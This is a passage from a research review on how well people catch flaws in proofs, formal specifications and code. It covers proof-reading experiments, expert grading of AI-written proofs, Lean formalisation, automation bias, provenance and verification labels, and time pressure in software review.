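| (c) | Goes straight from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| (d) | Assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The students were right 46% of the time at first and 81% of the time at the end. Selden and Selden compare the first figure to guessing, which is a little harsh because 28% of the first answers were "unsure", an option the students did not have at the end. A student who rejected every proof would have scored 75%, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. The detection rate, which is more informative, rose from 42% to 75%, and no student rejected the valid proof in either the first or the final verdict. This suggests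 that the students got better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones and did not just become more suspicious, although one valid proof is too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

The students also had help from the interviewer, who taught their course and asked them questions as they read. One student first called (d) a proof, then changed her mind after several questions and half a minute of silence. She didn't point out that the argument started in the wrong place until the interviewer asked where the m in "n = 3m" had come from. Her verdict was already correct by then, but a strict experimenter would not count her explanation, because she gave it after a hint.

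Argument (d) proves the converse of the claim. Most of the mistakes students noticed were small, such as a misused letter. A reader who checks the algebra line by line can easily miss that the argument proves the wrong direction. Lean would not accept (d) as a proof of the claim. It would accept a tidied version if someone had mistakenly formalized the claim as its converse, and then only a reader could catch the mistake.

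Weber also gave the mathematicians up to four harder arguments. Across all the arguments, they read 225 assertions that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, but properly proved the step in only 15 of those cases. In 19 they relied on examples alone. One mathematician, for instance, accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even number a, after trying only a = 2. The claim is true, but many false claims also hold for a = 2. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments may have made a similar mistake when they found one winning plan and accepted the specification.

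### Where readers look

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University. Each participant read six short arguments on a screen, including the four from the earlier studies, and judged each one valid or invalid. They worked alone and did not have to think aloud, a practice that can change how people reason.

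The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, but the students did not. One of the three is nine lines long, and its only false step is the fifth line, which claims that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected this argument, compared with 55% of the students.

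The two groups took about the same time overall, but the students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas and the mathematicians spent 45%. The mathematicians' eyes also moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the nine-line argument, they did this especially often where a line needed a justification that the argument left out. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were trying to work out why one line followed from the previous one.

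This fits the assertion for `common`, where every clause looked right and the flaw was in how they combined. But the eye movements don't show that moving back and forth helps people find flaws, because the mathematicians also knew far more mathematics, and that alone could explain their better verdicts.

The recordings contradicted some mathematicians' beliefs about how they read proofs. Several of Weber's participants said that they first skim a proof to see its overall structure, but Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this. On average, their mathematicians had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line, and one who said afterwards that she usually skims first had not done so. Skimming might be more useful for longer proofs, but experimenters still shouldn't rely on reviewers' own accounts of how they check. For example, six of Weber's eight mathematicians said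 they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, but he found that they used similar processes on the arguments he attributed to students and on the harder ones he attributed to mathematicians.

### When the experts disagree

Five of Weber's mathematicians called argument (c) invalid, two called it valid and one would not decide. They all saw the same gap and knew how to fill it, using the theorem that a prime number dividing a product must divide one of the factors. They disagreed about whether a student on that course could use the theorem without mentioning it.

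The mathematicians' score on (c) depends on the answer key. If the key marks (c) as flawed, five of the eight caught the flaw, but if it marks (c) as sound, those five raised a false alarm. One of Weber's eight mathematicians also rejected (b), the valid proof, because of its awkward opening, and five of the 12 in the eye-tracking study rejected it too. One of those five said that it had most of the ingredients but in the wrong order and with little explanation.

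The mathematicians in the eye-tracking study split six to six on another argument, which used properties of the number e. One mathematician was unsure which definitions it started from. Another thought it was probably valid but hid a lot of assumptions. Inglis and Alcock suggest that such splits may have arisen because some readers missed a problem that others saw, or because readers had different standards for what a proof can leave out.

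Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked a larger group of 109 mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians again disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. The researchers then showed mathematicians who had accepted it a reason that others had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. This suggests that their standards differed, because if they had just overlooked the problem, many more should have changed their verdict once they saw it.

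In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus on typical proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they considered unusual. So it is a little surprising that so many people rejected (b), an ordinary proof by contradiction. They may have been strict because they thought they were marking a student's work. Some of the mathematicians Weber studied said that students should get less leeway than professionals.

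In an experiment on detecting flaws, a false step with a counterexample works much better than a gap. Nobody can reasonably defend the claim about remainders after seeing the number 9. Researchers who include gaps have to tell participants what a proof may assume, and some items will still be disputed. If they drop those items, the rest will probably be easier than real work, and the detection rate will look too high.

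Formal proofs avoid this dispute because a proof checker accepts no gaps. But people can still disagree in the same way when they judge a specification. Two reviewers may both notice that a sorting specification omits running time and disagree about whether that is a flaw.

### Grading proofs written by AI

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. Its organisers did not grade the first batch of solutions, in February 2026, and some were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the next batch, the organisers recruited expert referees.

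*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to two or three of the 30 referees, who met at Harvard for two days. The referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own verdicts. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection. The organisers told referees who were unsure whether an error was minor or major to ask themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a further review.

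At least one system got a passing grade, meaning flawless or needing minor revisions, on seven of the ten problems. The referees often complained that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. Some solutions claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result they needed. Such proofs are hard to review because most of what the reader checks is correct and the weakest step has the least explanation.

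The referees disagreed fairly often. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used their reports to build a test for AI judges. It left out one system, whose proofs each contained many errors. Of the 29 or 30 solutions from the other three systems, it kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. Some disagreements may have been mild, since two referees can agree that a proof has an error but disagree about how much work the proof needs.

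Of the 16 remaining proofs, 13 were flawed and three were correct. With only three correct proofs, a judge's false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The answer key also depends on the referees, so it leaves out any error they all missed. *QEDBench* (2026), which compares AI judges with people on university-level proofs, also uses grades from experts with PhD-level training as its reference. Such tests can measure how closely an AI judge matches experts, but not how many errors the experts miss.

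A later round of First Proof, published in October 2026, replaced the four categories with a numerical score. A solution passed if the referees' average correctness score was at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the best of five systems passed nine of the ten problems and the worst passed none. Averages make it easy to rank systems but hide disagreements between referees.

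People can also check the errors that an AI judge reports. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with human ones and reported 29 errors. Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, confirmed 26 of them (about 90%) and overturned three. In those three cases, the judge had marked the AI proofs as incomplete for leaving out cube numbers, which the human proof covered, although the statements were only about squares. This check did not measure how many errors the judge missed, or how many the two authors would have found without its list.

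Researchers could measure what human graders miss by making one step false in some correct proofs and leaving others unaltered. First Proof was designed instead to test what AI systems could solve.

### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Garg (2026) describes *EconCSLib*, a Lean library and set of tools for formalising research papers on economics and computation. AI agents write the Lean code. The difficulty is in the statements. By July 2026 the library contained 20 fully formalised papers, 14 of them by Garg, and nearly a million lines of Lean.

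Nobody has to read most of those lines. For each paper, the agents put the definitions and theorem statements, without the proofs, in one short file. A dashboard lets a person compare these statements with the paper and record which ones they have checked. A language model also checks whether each statement in the paper has a Lean counterpart and whether the translation is accurate.

Garg writes that formalisation errors are most common when statements are translated, and that the number of contributors who know enough Lean limits how many translations can be checked. This is a problem because the project mainly aims to let researchers formalise their papers without learning Lean. Researchers know better than anyone what their own theorems are supposed to mean, but may not be able to read the formal versions. A Lean expert can read them but may not notice that an economic assumption is missing.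 The language model's check may help, but it can miss things, as a person can.

In other projects, experts rate formalisations. *ProofLoom* (2026) formalises research on optimisation under uncertainty. A person and a language model independently rated the output of seven systems on 15 tasks, using a seven-point scale that caps the score of any formalisation with a serious defect. When the two agreed, the person's rating stood, so a formalisation kept too high a score if both missed the same defect.

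None of this work measures how often people catch misformalised theorems, which are formal statements that differ from the theorems they are meant to express. The Annals audit did not count the flaws that readers had caught, and the participants in the experiment by Collins and colleagues wrote their own statements. The nearest measurements come from other notations, such as the temporal logic formulas that students misread about a quarter of the time. Applying that figure to Lean would be risky, because much of a Lean statement's meaning can be in definitions elsewhere in the file.

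### Does the formal proof follow the argument?

Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. This is harmless for verified code, because users care about what the program does, not how the proof works. But it matters when someone formalises a written proof to check whether it is right. If the formal proof takes another route, the theorem is true but the written proof may still contain a mistake.

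*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Euclid's *Elements*, the proposition that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. Euclid assumes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other and derives a contradiction. A much shorter Lean proof flips the triangle over and lays it on top of itself. Lean accepts the short proof, and would accept it even if Euclid's argument were wrong.

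Their system, Pistis, tries to turn each sentence of a written proof into a matching formal step. To test it, they ran a double-blind review that compared its proofs with those from LeanEuclid, an earlier formalisation of Book I. The 14 reviewers were researchers and students from outside the team who knew Lean and geometry. Each received ten propositions chosen at random from a sample of 30. For each one, they saw Euclid's text and the two formal proofs in random order, and could step through the proofs in Lean. The team had removed non-mathematical details that might show which system each proof came from.

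The reviewers completed 127 assignments. They gave the Pistis proofs an average of 4.52 for how faithfully the steps followed the text, compared with 3.68 for the LeanEuclid proofs. They preferred the Pistis proof in 73% of comparisons for how well it represented the textbook, 63% for mathematical clarity and 62% overall.

Random order and hidden names protect well against favouritism, and experiments on specifications could easily use both. Judges could still tell some proofs apart, because a proof with one step per sentence looks different from one that leaves several sentences to automation. The 127 assignments are also not independent, since they come from 14 people and 30 propositions. Even so, a preference this broad probably reflects a real difference between the two sets of proofs.

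The reviewers' ratings do not measure how well they would detect an unfaithful step. As in the SpecSyn study, a reviewer who overlooks a flaw gives a high rating. Reviewers can also be right that one proof is more faithful than another while missing the same kind of flaw in both. Testing detection would require planting errors in the proofs here too.

The *Elements* project produced good material for such a test. Pistis marked 52 gaps and mistakes in the first three books, including two wrong citations in the English translation. In one, Euclid cuts a line in half, but the translation cites the proposition about cutting an *angle* in half, which comes just before the right one. An experimenter could make the same swap in other proofs and count how many reviewers notice.

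## Trust in the tool

The people who compared proofs of Euclid's propositions did not know which system had written each proof, but reviewers at work usually do. They may see a provenance label, which shows whether a person or an AI system wrote the code, or a verification label, which marks the code as accepted by a proof checker. Either label could change how hard a reviewer looks for flaws.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

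*Trust* is the attitude that a tool will help when the outcome is uncertain and the user could lose by depending on it. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as approving a specification without reading it closely because no tool has reported a problem. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, as a proof checker is for most of its users.

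Lee and See use *misuse* to mean relying on automation inappropriately and *disuse* to mean rejecting its capabilities. A reviewer misuses a proof checker by treating an accepted proof as evidence that the specification is complete. Working through a 160-line proof by hand after the checker has accepted it would be disuse.

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

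*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

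| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 (implied by the total) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. They still did better overall. Per event, the aid raised the number of correct responses by about 0.13 when it was right and lowered it by about 0.51 when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would improve overall performance as long as it was wrong on fewer than about one event in five. So relying on an imperfect tool can be sensible, although these students could have avoided the errors by checking the gauges.

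### Why a questionnaire does not measure reliance

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were actually 94%. Someone who read only their questionnaires would conclude that they trusted the aid too little.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which professional pilots showed a similar mismatch. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut down an engine. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

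In Skitka's experiment, students who said afterward on a questionnaire that the aid made them more accurate also tended to have made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59). A questionnaire may help identify who relies on a tool more than others do, but it cannot measure how many errors that reliance causes. Because these students answered after the session, they may also have been describing what they had just done. To measure reliance, researchers have to compare people's decisions with and without the tool's output.

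Simple warnings may not change the behaviour either. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for some, told some that they must verify every instruction, and gave some a partner. None of this significantly reduced either kind of error. Training that explained both kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with the normal training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

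### Labels for AI-written code

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether labeling a revision as the work of a person or an AI system changes reviewers' decisions. Each of 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. The researchers varied the label and the complexity of the code, and controlled for whether the revision was correct. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Neither the label nor its interaction with complexity had a statistically supported effect.

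A null result from 385 single decisions doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If half the participants saw each label and about half of each group accepted the revision, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance rates is about ten percentage points either way. If half the revisions were incorrect, the margin for those is about 14 points. The finding on complexity also has two possible explanations. Reviewers of complex code were either more willing to accept any revision, in which case they also accepted more correct ones, or worse at telling correct revisions from incorrect ones.

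Labelling code as AI-generated may change how people read it without changing what they decide. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The code came from two open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written all of it. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictitious tool, and rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

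Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about five seconds to a six-line passage that usually took 15, and about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, to a 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short or simple passages. The label did not change the length of the eye's jumps between resting points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness because short jumps are typical of close reading.

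Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The recordings show more time spent on that code but no closer reading, at least by this measure. Another 20 of the 32 said they had used the same approach and criteria for all the code, but they still tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention.

We don't know whether the extra time helped anyone find a flaw. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files to make the reviews realistic, but they did not score detection and told participants so. The cause of the extra time is also uncertain, because the label did more than identify the code's origin. It also highlighted the passage and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between prompt and code to check that they matched. That is a good way to review,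 but it depends on having a description of what the code is meant to do, which a label with only the words "written by AI" would not provide.

An earlier eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues, summarised by Khojah and colleagues, found that people who knew a language model had written the code searched more and looked back and forth between code and comments more often. Their mental workload also rose, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The guide recommends showing provenance where the review takes place, but notes that a label does not verify the code.

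Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' ratings in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomized whether the page listed the code's author as Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior), and whether the accompanying message disclosed AI use.

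Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on engineers' ratings of the code or its author. However, they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it was shown with a senior author's job title. Seniority raised ratings of the code by 0.15 standard deviations and ratings of the author's competence by 0.18. This makes the null result for AI more convincing, because it shows that information displayed beside the code could influence these reviewers. But they may have noticed a job title more readily than an AI disclosure in a line of a message. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers analysed ratings and the number of comments, not which bugs the reviewers found.

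### Why earlier studies found a penalty

Butler and colleagues designed their experiment to test three earlier findings. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, that people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. Gai and colleagues found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated coworkers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Huang and colleagues (not the team that tested bug repairs in Eiffel) found that software engineers rejected code changes more often when they were labeled as machine-written, in a brain-imaging study that predates modern language models.

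Familiarity with AI is the most plausible reason for the difference. In the Chinese study, engineers who had not adopted AI tools gave a clear penalty (0.46 standard deviations), while adopters gave almost none (0.02). Only 41% of that workforce had adopted the tools, whereas 98% of the Microsoft participants used AI to write code. The comparison within the Chinese company is useful because everyone worked for the same employer and saw the same kind of disclosure. But it doesn't prove that using AI removes the penalty, since people who already thought well of AI were probably quicker to adopt it.

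Another possible reason is that the labels described different authors. In the brain-imaging study, the supposed author was a machine working alone, whereas at Microsoft it was a person who had used AI and remained responsible for the code. But Singh and colleagues found no penalty, and they probably would have if this difference mattered a great deal, because their labels contrasted a person with an AI system. Schilke and Reimann argue for the opposite pattern, in which people trust a colleague who discloses AI use less than they trust an AI agent working alone.

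Many of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the disclosure. It appeared without highlighting in the message accompanying the code, and the researchers did not ask each participant whether they had noticed it. However, 12% of the written feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% of the other feedback, so some participants had noticed the label.

On the scale that Gai and colleagues used, the confidence interval for the Microsoft penalty reaches about 0.27, just short of the 0.31 found in China. The null result from Butler and colleagues therefore rules out a penalty as large as the Chinese one in the average review, but not among engineers who noticed the disclosure. If only 70% noticed it and gave a penalty of 0.31, while the rest gave none, the average penalty would be about 0.22, which is inside the interval.

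Even where a provenance label makes reviewers judge work more harshly, it may only make them more likely to reject it, without changing how well they distinguish correct work from incorrect work (d′). Of the studies that varied a provenance label, only Singh and colleagues' study compared decisions on correct and incorrect work, and it found no effect. A provenance label probably has little effect on how well reviewers who use AI every day detect flaws.

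### Starting from an automated review

A tool that comments on the code gives reviewers much more to rely on than a label does. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues, ranging from poor documentation to wrong logic, in 12 short Java and Python programs. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with professional experience. Developers did a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), which they could edit. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and presented it as automated.

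| | From scratch | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of those, issues the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

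ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews finished with 50%, no more than those who started from scratch. If they had found half of the issues ChatGPT missed, they would have finished with about 71%. That estimate is somewhat generous, because the missed issues were probably harder to find. One was a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8. Even so, 50% is far below 71%, so the developers added very little to what ChatGPT had found.

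Developers given ChatGPT's review seem to have looked mainly where it had already commented, since they tended to stay near the lines it had picked out. Those working from scratch varied more in which parts of a program they commented on. The longer reviews also looked better than they were, because many of the additional issues were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3, and gave ChatGPT's additional issues an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones.

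These are omission errors if the developers would have found the missing issues without ChatGPT's review. The evidence that they would have is limited, because each condition had only 24 reviews. In the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT's review left the odds of finding a planted issue almost unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about twice. The experiment provides less evidence about commission errors. On average, developers accepted every comment in the complete review, but those comments were correct. The researchers would have needed to plant wrong comments to find out whether developers would accept them.

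GPT-4 is now an old model, and current systems would find more of the planted issues. Final reviews would improve, but developers could still stay close to the tool's comments, and the remaining flaws would be the ones the tool missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before consulting the automated review. The same order would suit a specification that an AI system has audited.

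### What an accepted proof justifies

A provenance label is only weak evidence about a particular piece of code, but a verification label is stronger evidence because an accepted proof shows that the program meets its specification. A reviewer who ignored it would waste effort. For the LeetCode problems, a verification label would justify lowering the estimated chance of a flaw from about 7% to 4 or 5%. It would not justify lowering the estimate to nearly zero, because the proof does not show that the specification is correct.

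This mistake only partly matches those in the aviation research. Skitka's aid was sometimes wrong, and students could see that from the gauges, whereas a proof checker can be right about the proof while the user draws the wrong conclusion from its result. The nearest equivalent is an omission error, since the checker doesn't flag a weak postcondition and the reviewer doesn't look for one. The 41% rate of missed events shouldn't be applied to specifications, though, because a missing clause is harder to notice than a gauge in its red zone, and even a careful reader can overlook it.

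None of these experiments varied a verification label or a notice that the code had passed its checks, so the closest evidence is indirect. According to Khojah and colleagues' summary, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. One participant in the CodeForgeAI experiment said he would glance at the code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise depend on the test cases. In the Dafny experiment by Carreira and colleagues, some students trusted ChatGPT because the verifier could check its suggestions.

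Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who write code for an unfamiliar system have to understand the system first, or their code will fail. But people who review an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests can approve it in the false belief that they understand it. The argument also applies to verified code, because writing a specification by hand forces the programmer to think about what the program should do. It is only an argument, however, and it doesn't show that telling reviewers the code has passed does any harm, since they might understand the change just as poorly without being told.

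A verification label could improve detection. Reviewers who know that the program meets its specification can stop checking the program and spend their time on the specification, where the remaining flaws are. An experiment would mainly have to find out whether they do this. If they do, d′ should rise. If they treat the label as approval of the whole item, they will accept more specifications, both sound and flawed, and c will rise. If the label makes them read less carefully, d′ should fall.

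### Changing the belief and keeping the code

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers need to show the same item with and without it. Khojah and colleagues did this by rotating labels over fixed passages. If they had compared AI-written code with human-written code, differences in style or quality could have explained the result.

A false label about authorship works only if participants believe it. Khojah and colleagues ran a pilot with three doctoral students to find passages that reviewers would plausibly take for a language model's work. Their invitation described a study of code review and didn't mention AI, so that nobody would guess the purpose in advance. Tufano and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase a review they had written themselves so that its style matched that of its supposed author.

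Researchers can test the effect of a verification notice without deceiving participants if they use only items that a proof checker has accepted, including the flawed ones, and show the notice on some of them. They also have to hide other signs of acceptance, such as the blue ticks in Lean's editor. Participants who see items both with and without the notice may assume that those without it failed verification. Showing one group the notice on every item and another group no notices avoids this problem but requires more participants.

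The displays should differ only in the information being tested. A highlighted notice with a prompt attached changes where people look and what they know about the intention, as well as what they believe about the author. The other condition can replace the notice with a neutral line of the same length and prominence, such as the date of the last change. A third version of the notice could add that the checker has not compared the specification with the user's description. If that sentence removed the harm, people probably misunderstood what verification covers. If it made no difference, they may understand the limits of verification and still read less carefully, as the pilots did with the fire message.

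Researchers must then check that participants noticed the label and understood it as intended. Asking during the task would draw attention to the label, so the questions should come after the last item. Participants can first report whether they saw a label and what they remember of its content, and then whether an accepted proof shows that the specification matches the description. Skitka asked such questions and found that three of the 40 students with the aid remembered it as fully reliable, despite the warning.

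Reviewers' memory is an imperfect measure of what they noticed. Butler and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which every participant looked at the author's picture on a code-review page, but only 2% reported doing so. A reviewer who can't recall a verification label may still have seen it and relied on it. Eye tracking can show whether a reviewer looked at the label, but not what they concluded from it.

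People who miss a label make its average effect look smaller. If a label makes those who see it accept 15 percentage points more of the flawed items, and only 60% see it, the measured difference is nine points. Dropping the people who missed it could bias the comparison, because those who notice a label may be more careful readers in general, and researchers can't pick out the equally careful people in a group that had no label. The main comparison should therefore include everyone in their randomly assigned group, with the share who noticed the label reported next to it.

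## Time pressure

A reviewer in a hurry has good reason to rely on a verification label, since reading it takes a second and reading the specification may take ten minutes. Hurry can also make people miss flaws when there is no label. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, cites a survey in which companies named time pressure more often than any other obstacle to software reviews.

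### Deadlines, felt pressure, workload and fatigue

People use "time pressure" for several conditions, which experimenters have to create and measure in different ways.

| Condition | Meaning | How to create it | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | A limit on the time for an item or session | Stop the work at a set time | Time used; share of items unfinished |
| Felt time pressure | A sense that time is short | Show a countdown or reward speed | Questionnaire after the task |
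| Workload | The amount and difficulty of the work | Give more or harder items, with enough time for each | Number and length of items; ratings of mental demand |
| Fatigue | Tiredness from earlier work | Place the same items early or late in a long session | Change in d′ and c over the session; ratings of tiredness |

These conditions often occur together. Doubling the number of specifications in a one-hour session raises the workload and halves the time for each. People without a deadline may work longer and be more tired by the end, which would hide some of the benefit of extra time. Breaks and a random order of items reduce this problem.

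People can also feel more hurried without finding a task more demanding in other ways. NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about how demanding a task was, has one question about how hurried the pace felt and others about mental demand, effort and frustration. In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) rewarded students for finishing a review quickly. The students felt much more hurried (by about 1.7 standard deviations), but their other answers did not change significantly. Researchers who use the questionnaire should therefore report the answers to the question about pace separately.

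### Speed, accuracy and the threshold for rejecting

People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the *speed–accuracy trade-off*. A simple model shows why. Suppose a reviewer checks one detail after another, and each check adds a little evidence, mixed with random error, about whether the specification is flawed. After n checks, the average difference in evidence between flawed and sound items is n times as large as after one check, but the spread of the random errors is only √n times as large because they partly cancel out. d′ is the difference divided by the spread, so it grows in proportion to √n, and a reviewer with a quarter of the time has half the d′.

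The model overestimates how much extra time helps readers find flaws that they can't recognise. For example, someone who believes that the formula r → F(b) covers every moment will probably still believe it after an hour.

A deadline can also change how readily reviewers reject items. When time runs out, for example, they may accept any item in which they haven't found a flaw. The table shows what a deadline could do to a reviewer who starts with a d′ of 2 and no bias.

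| | d′ | c | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deadline | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Deadline lowers sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Deadline shifts bias towards accepting | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Deadline does both | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |

The detection rate falls to 69% whether the deadline lowers reviewers' sensitivity or shifts their bias, so researchers need the false-alarm rate to tell which has happened. If the deadline does both, the false-alarm rate stays at 16%, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the bias hasn't changed.

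The design of the task can shift reviewers toward accepting or rejecting under time pressure. A deadline makes accepting more attractive if reviewers have to give a case that exposes the flaw only when they reject. If they can reject with one click and leave the details to a colleague, a deadline may make them reject more.

### Requirements review and manual testing

The experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues is the closest in software engineering to a test of how time pressure affects specification review. Their 54 students reviewed requirements written in ordinary language, first for a cash machine and then for an online shop. They wrote test cases and listed defects, such as a missing rule for what happens when the machine runs out of money. In this crossover design, each student was meant to work under time pressure on one document and without it on the other, but some attended only one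 session, which left 97 sets of results.

The researchers multiplied each student's points by a number that fell steadily from 1.8 after 5 minutes to 0.2 after 85. They decided against a fixed limit because fast workers might not feel it and slow ones might give up, and against telling students to hurry because students could ignore the instruction. The multiplier puts some pressure on everybody, but it also changes what students are trying to achieve. A student who continues from minute 45 to minute 55 sees the multiplier fall from 1 to 0.8, and has to increase their total points by 25% in those ten minutes to break even. Stopping early can therefore be the best choice even for someone who expects to find more defects.

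Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, gave 79 students an actual deadline of two hours to test part of a text editor. The next year, 51 students tested the same part for as long as they liked, averaging 9.87 hours. The researchers had planted 24 defects in the editor, which also had some of its own.

| | Defects found per person | Defects found per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements review, reward for speed | 4.32 | 5.90 |
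| Requirements review, no reward for speed | 4.77 | 4.32 |
| Manual testing, two-hour limit | 7.58 | 3.79 |
| Manual testing, no limit | 11.28 | 1.14 |

In the requirements review, students under time pressure found more defects per hour (p = 0.002), although the hours include time spent writing test cases. They found slightly fewer defects in total, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.342).

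The pressure may still have reduced the number of defects students found, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 standard deviations fewer to 0.20 more. The test also treated the 97 results as if they came from 97 different people, which gives up the main advantage of a crossover design. A regression that accounted for the document being reviewed gave a p-value of 0.068. Students under pressure found fewer defects only in the cash machine document, which everyone reviewed first, so the effect may have depended on the document or on lack of practice.

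In manual testing, people working to a deadline found a third fewer defects in total but about three times as many per hour. Kuutila and colleagues calculated from the raw data that both differences are significant (p < 0.001). About 82% of the hurried testers' reports were valid, compared with 73% for the others, and they made roughly 1.6 invalid reports per person, compared with 4.1. A shift in bias would reduce both correct and false reports, but so would having less time. Researchers can't calculate d′ here, because someone exploring a program doesn't judge a fixed number of sound items.

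The size of the effect is uncertain because the two groups came from different years and worked in different places. The hurried students worked in a classroom with staff present, while the others worked on their own and reported their own hours. The hurried students also spent two hours on another part of the editor, which may have given them practice.

Mäntylä and Itkonen report that five hurried testers found 19.32 different defects in ten hours of combined work, 71% more than one unhurried tester found in about the same time. The gain comes from the number of testers, not from the time pressure, since five unhurried testers found 25.41.

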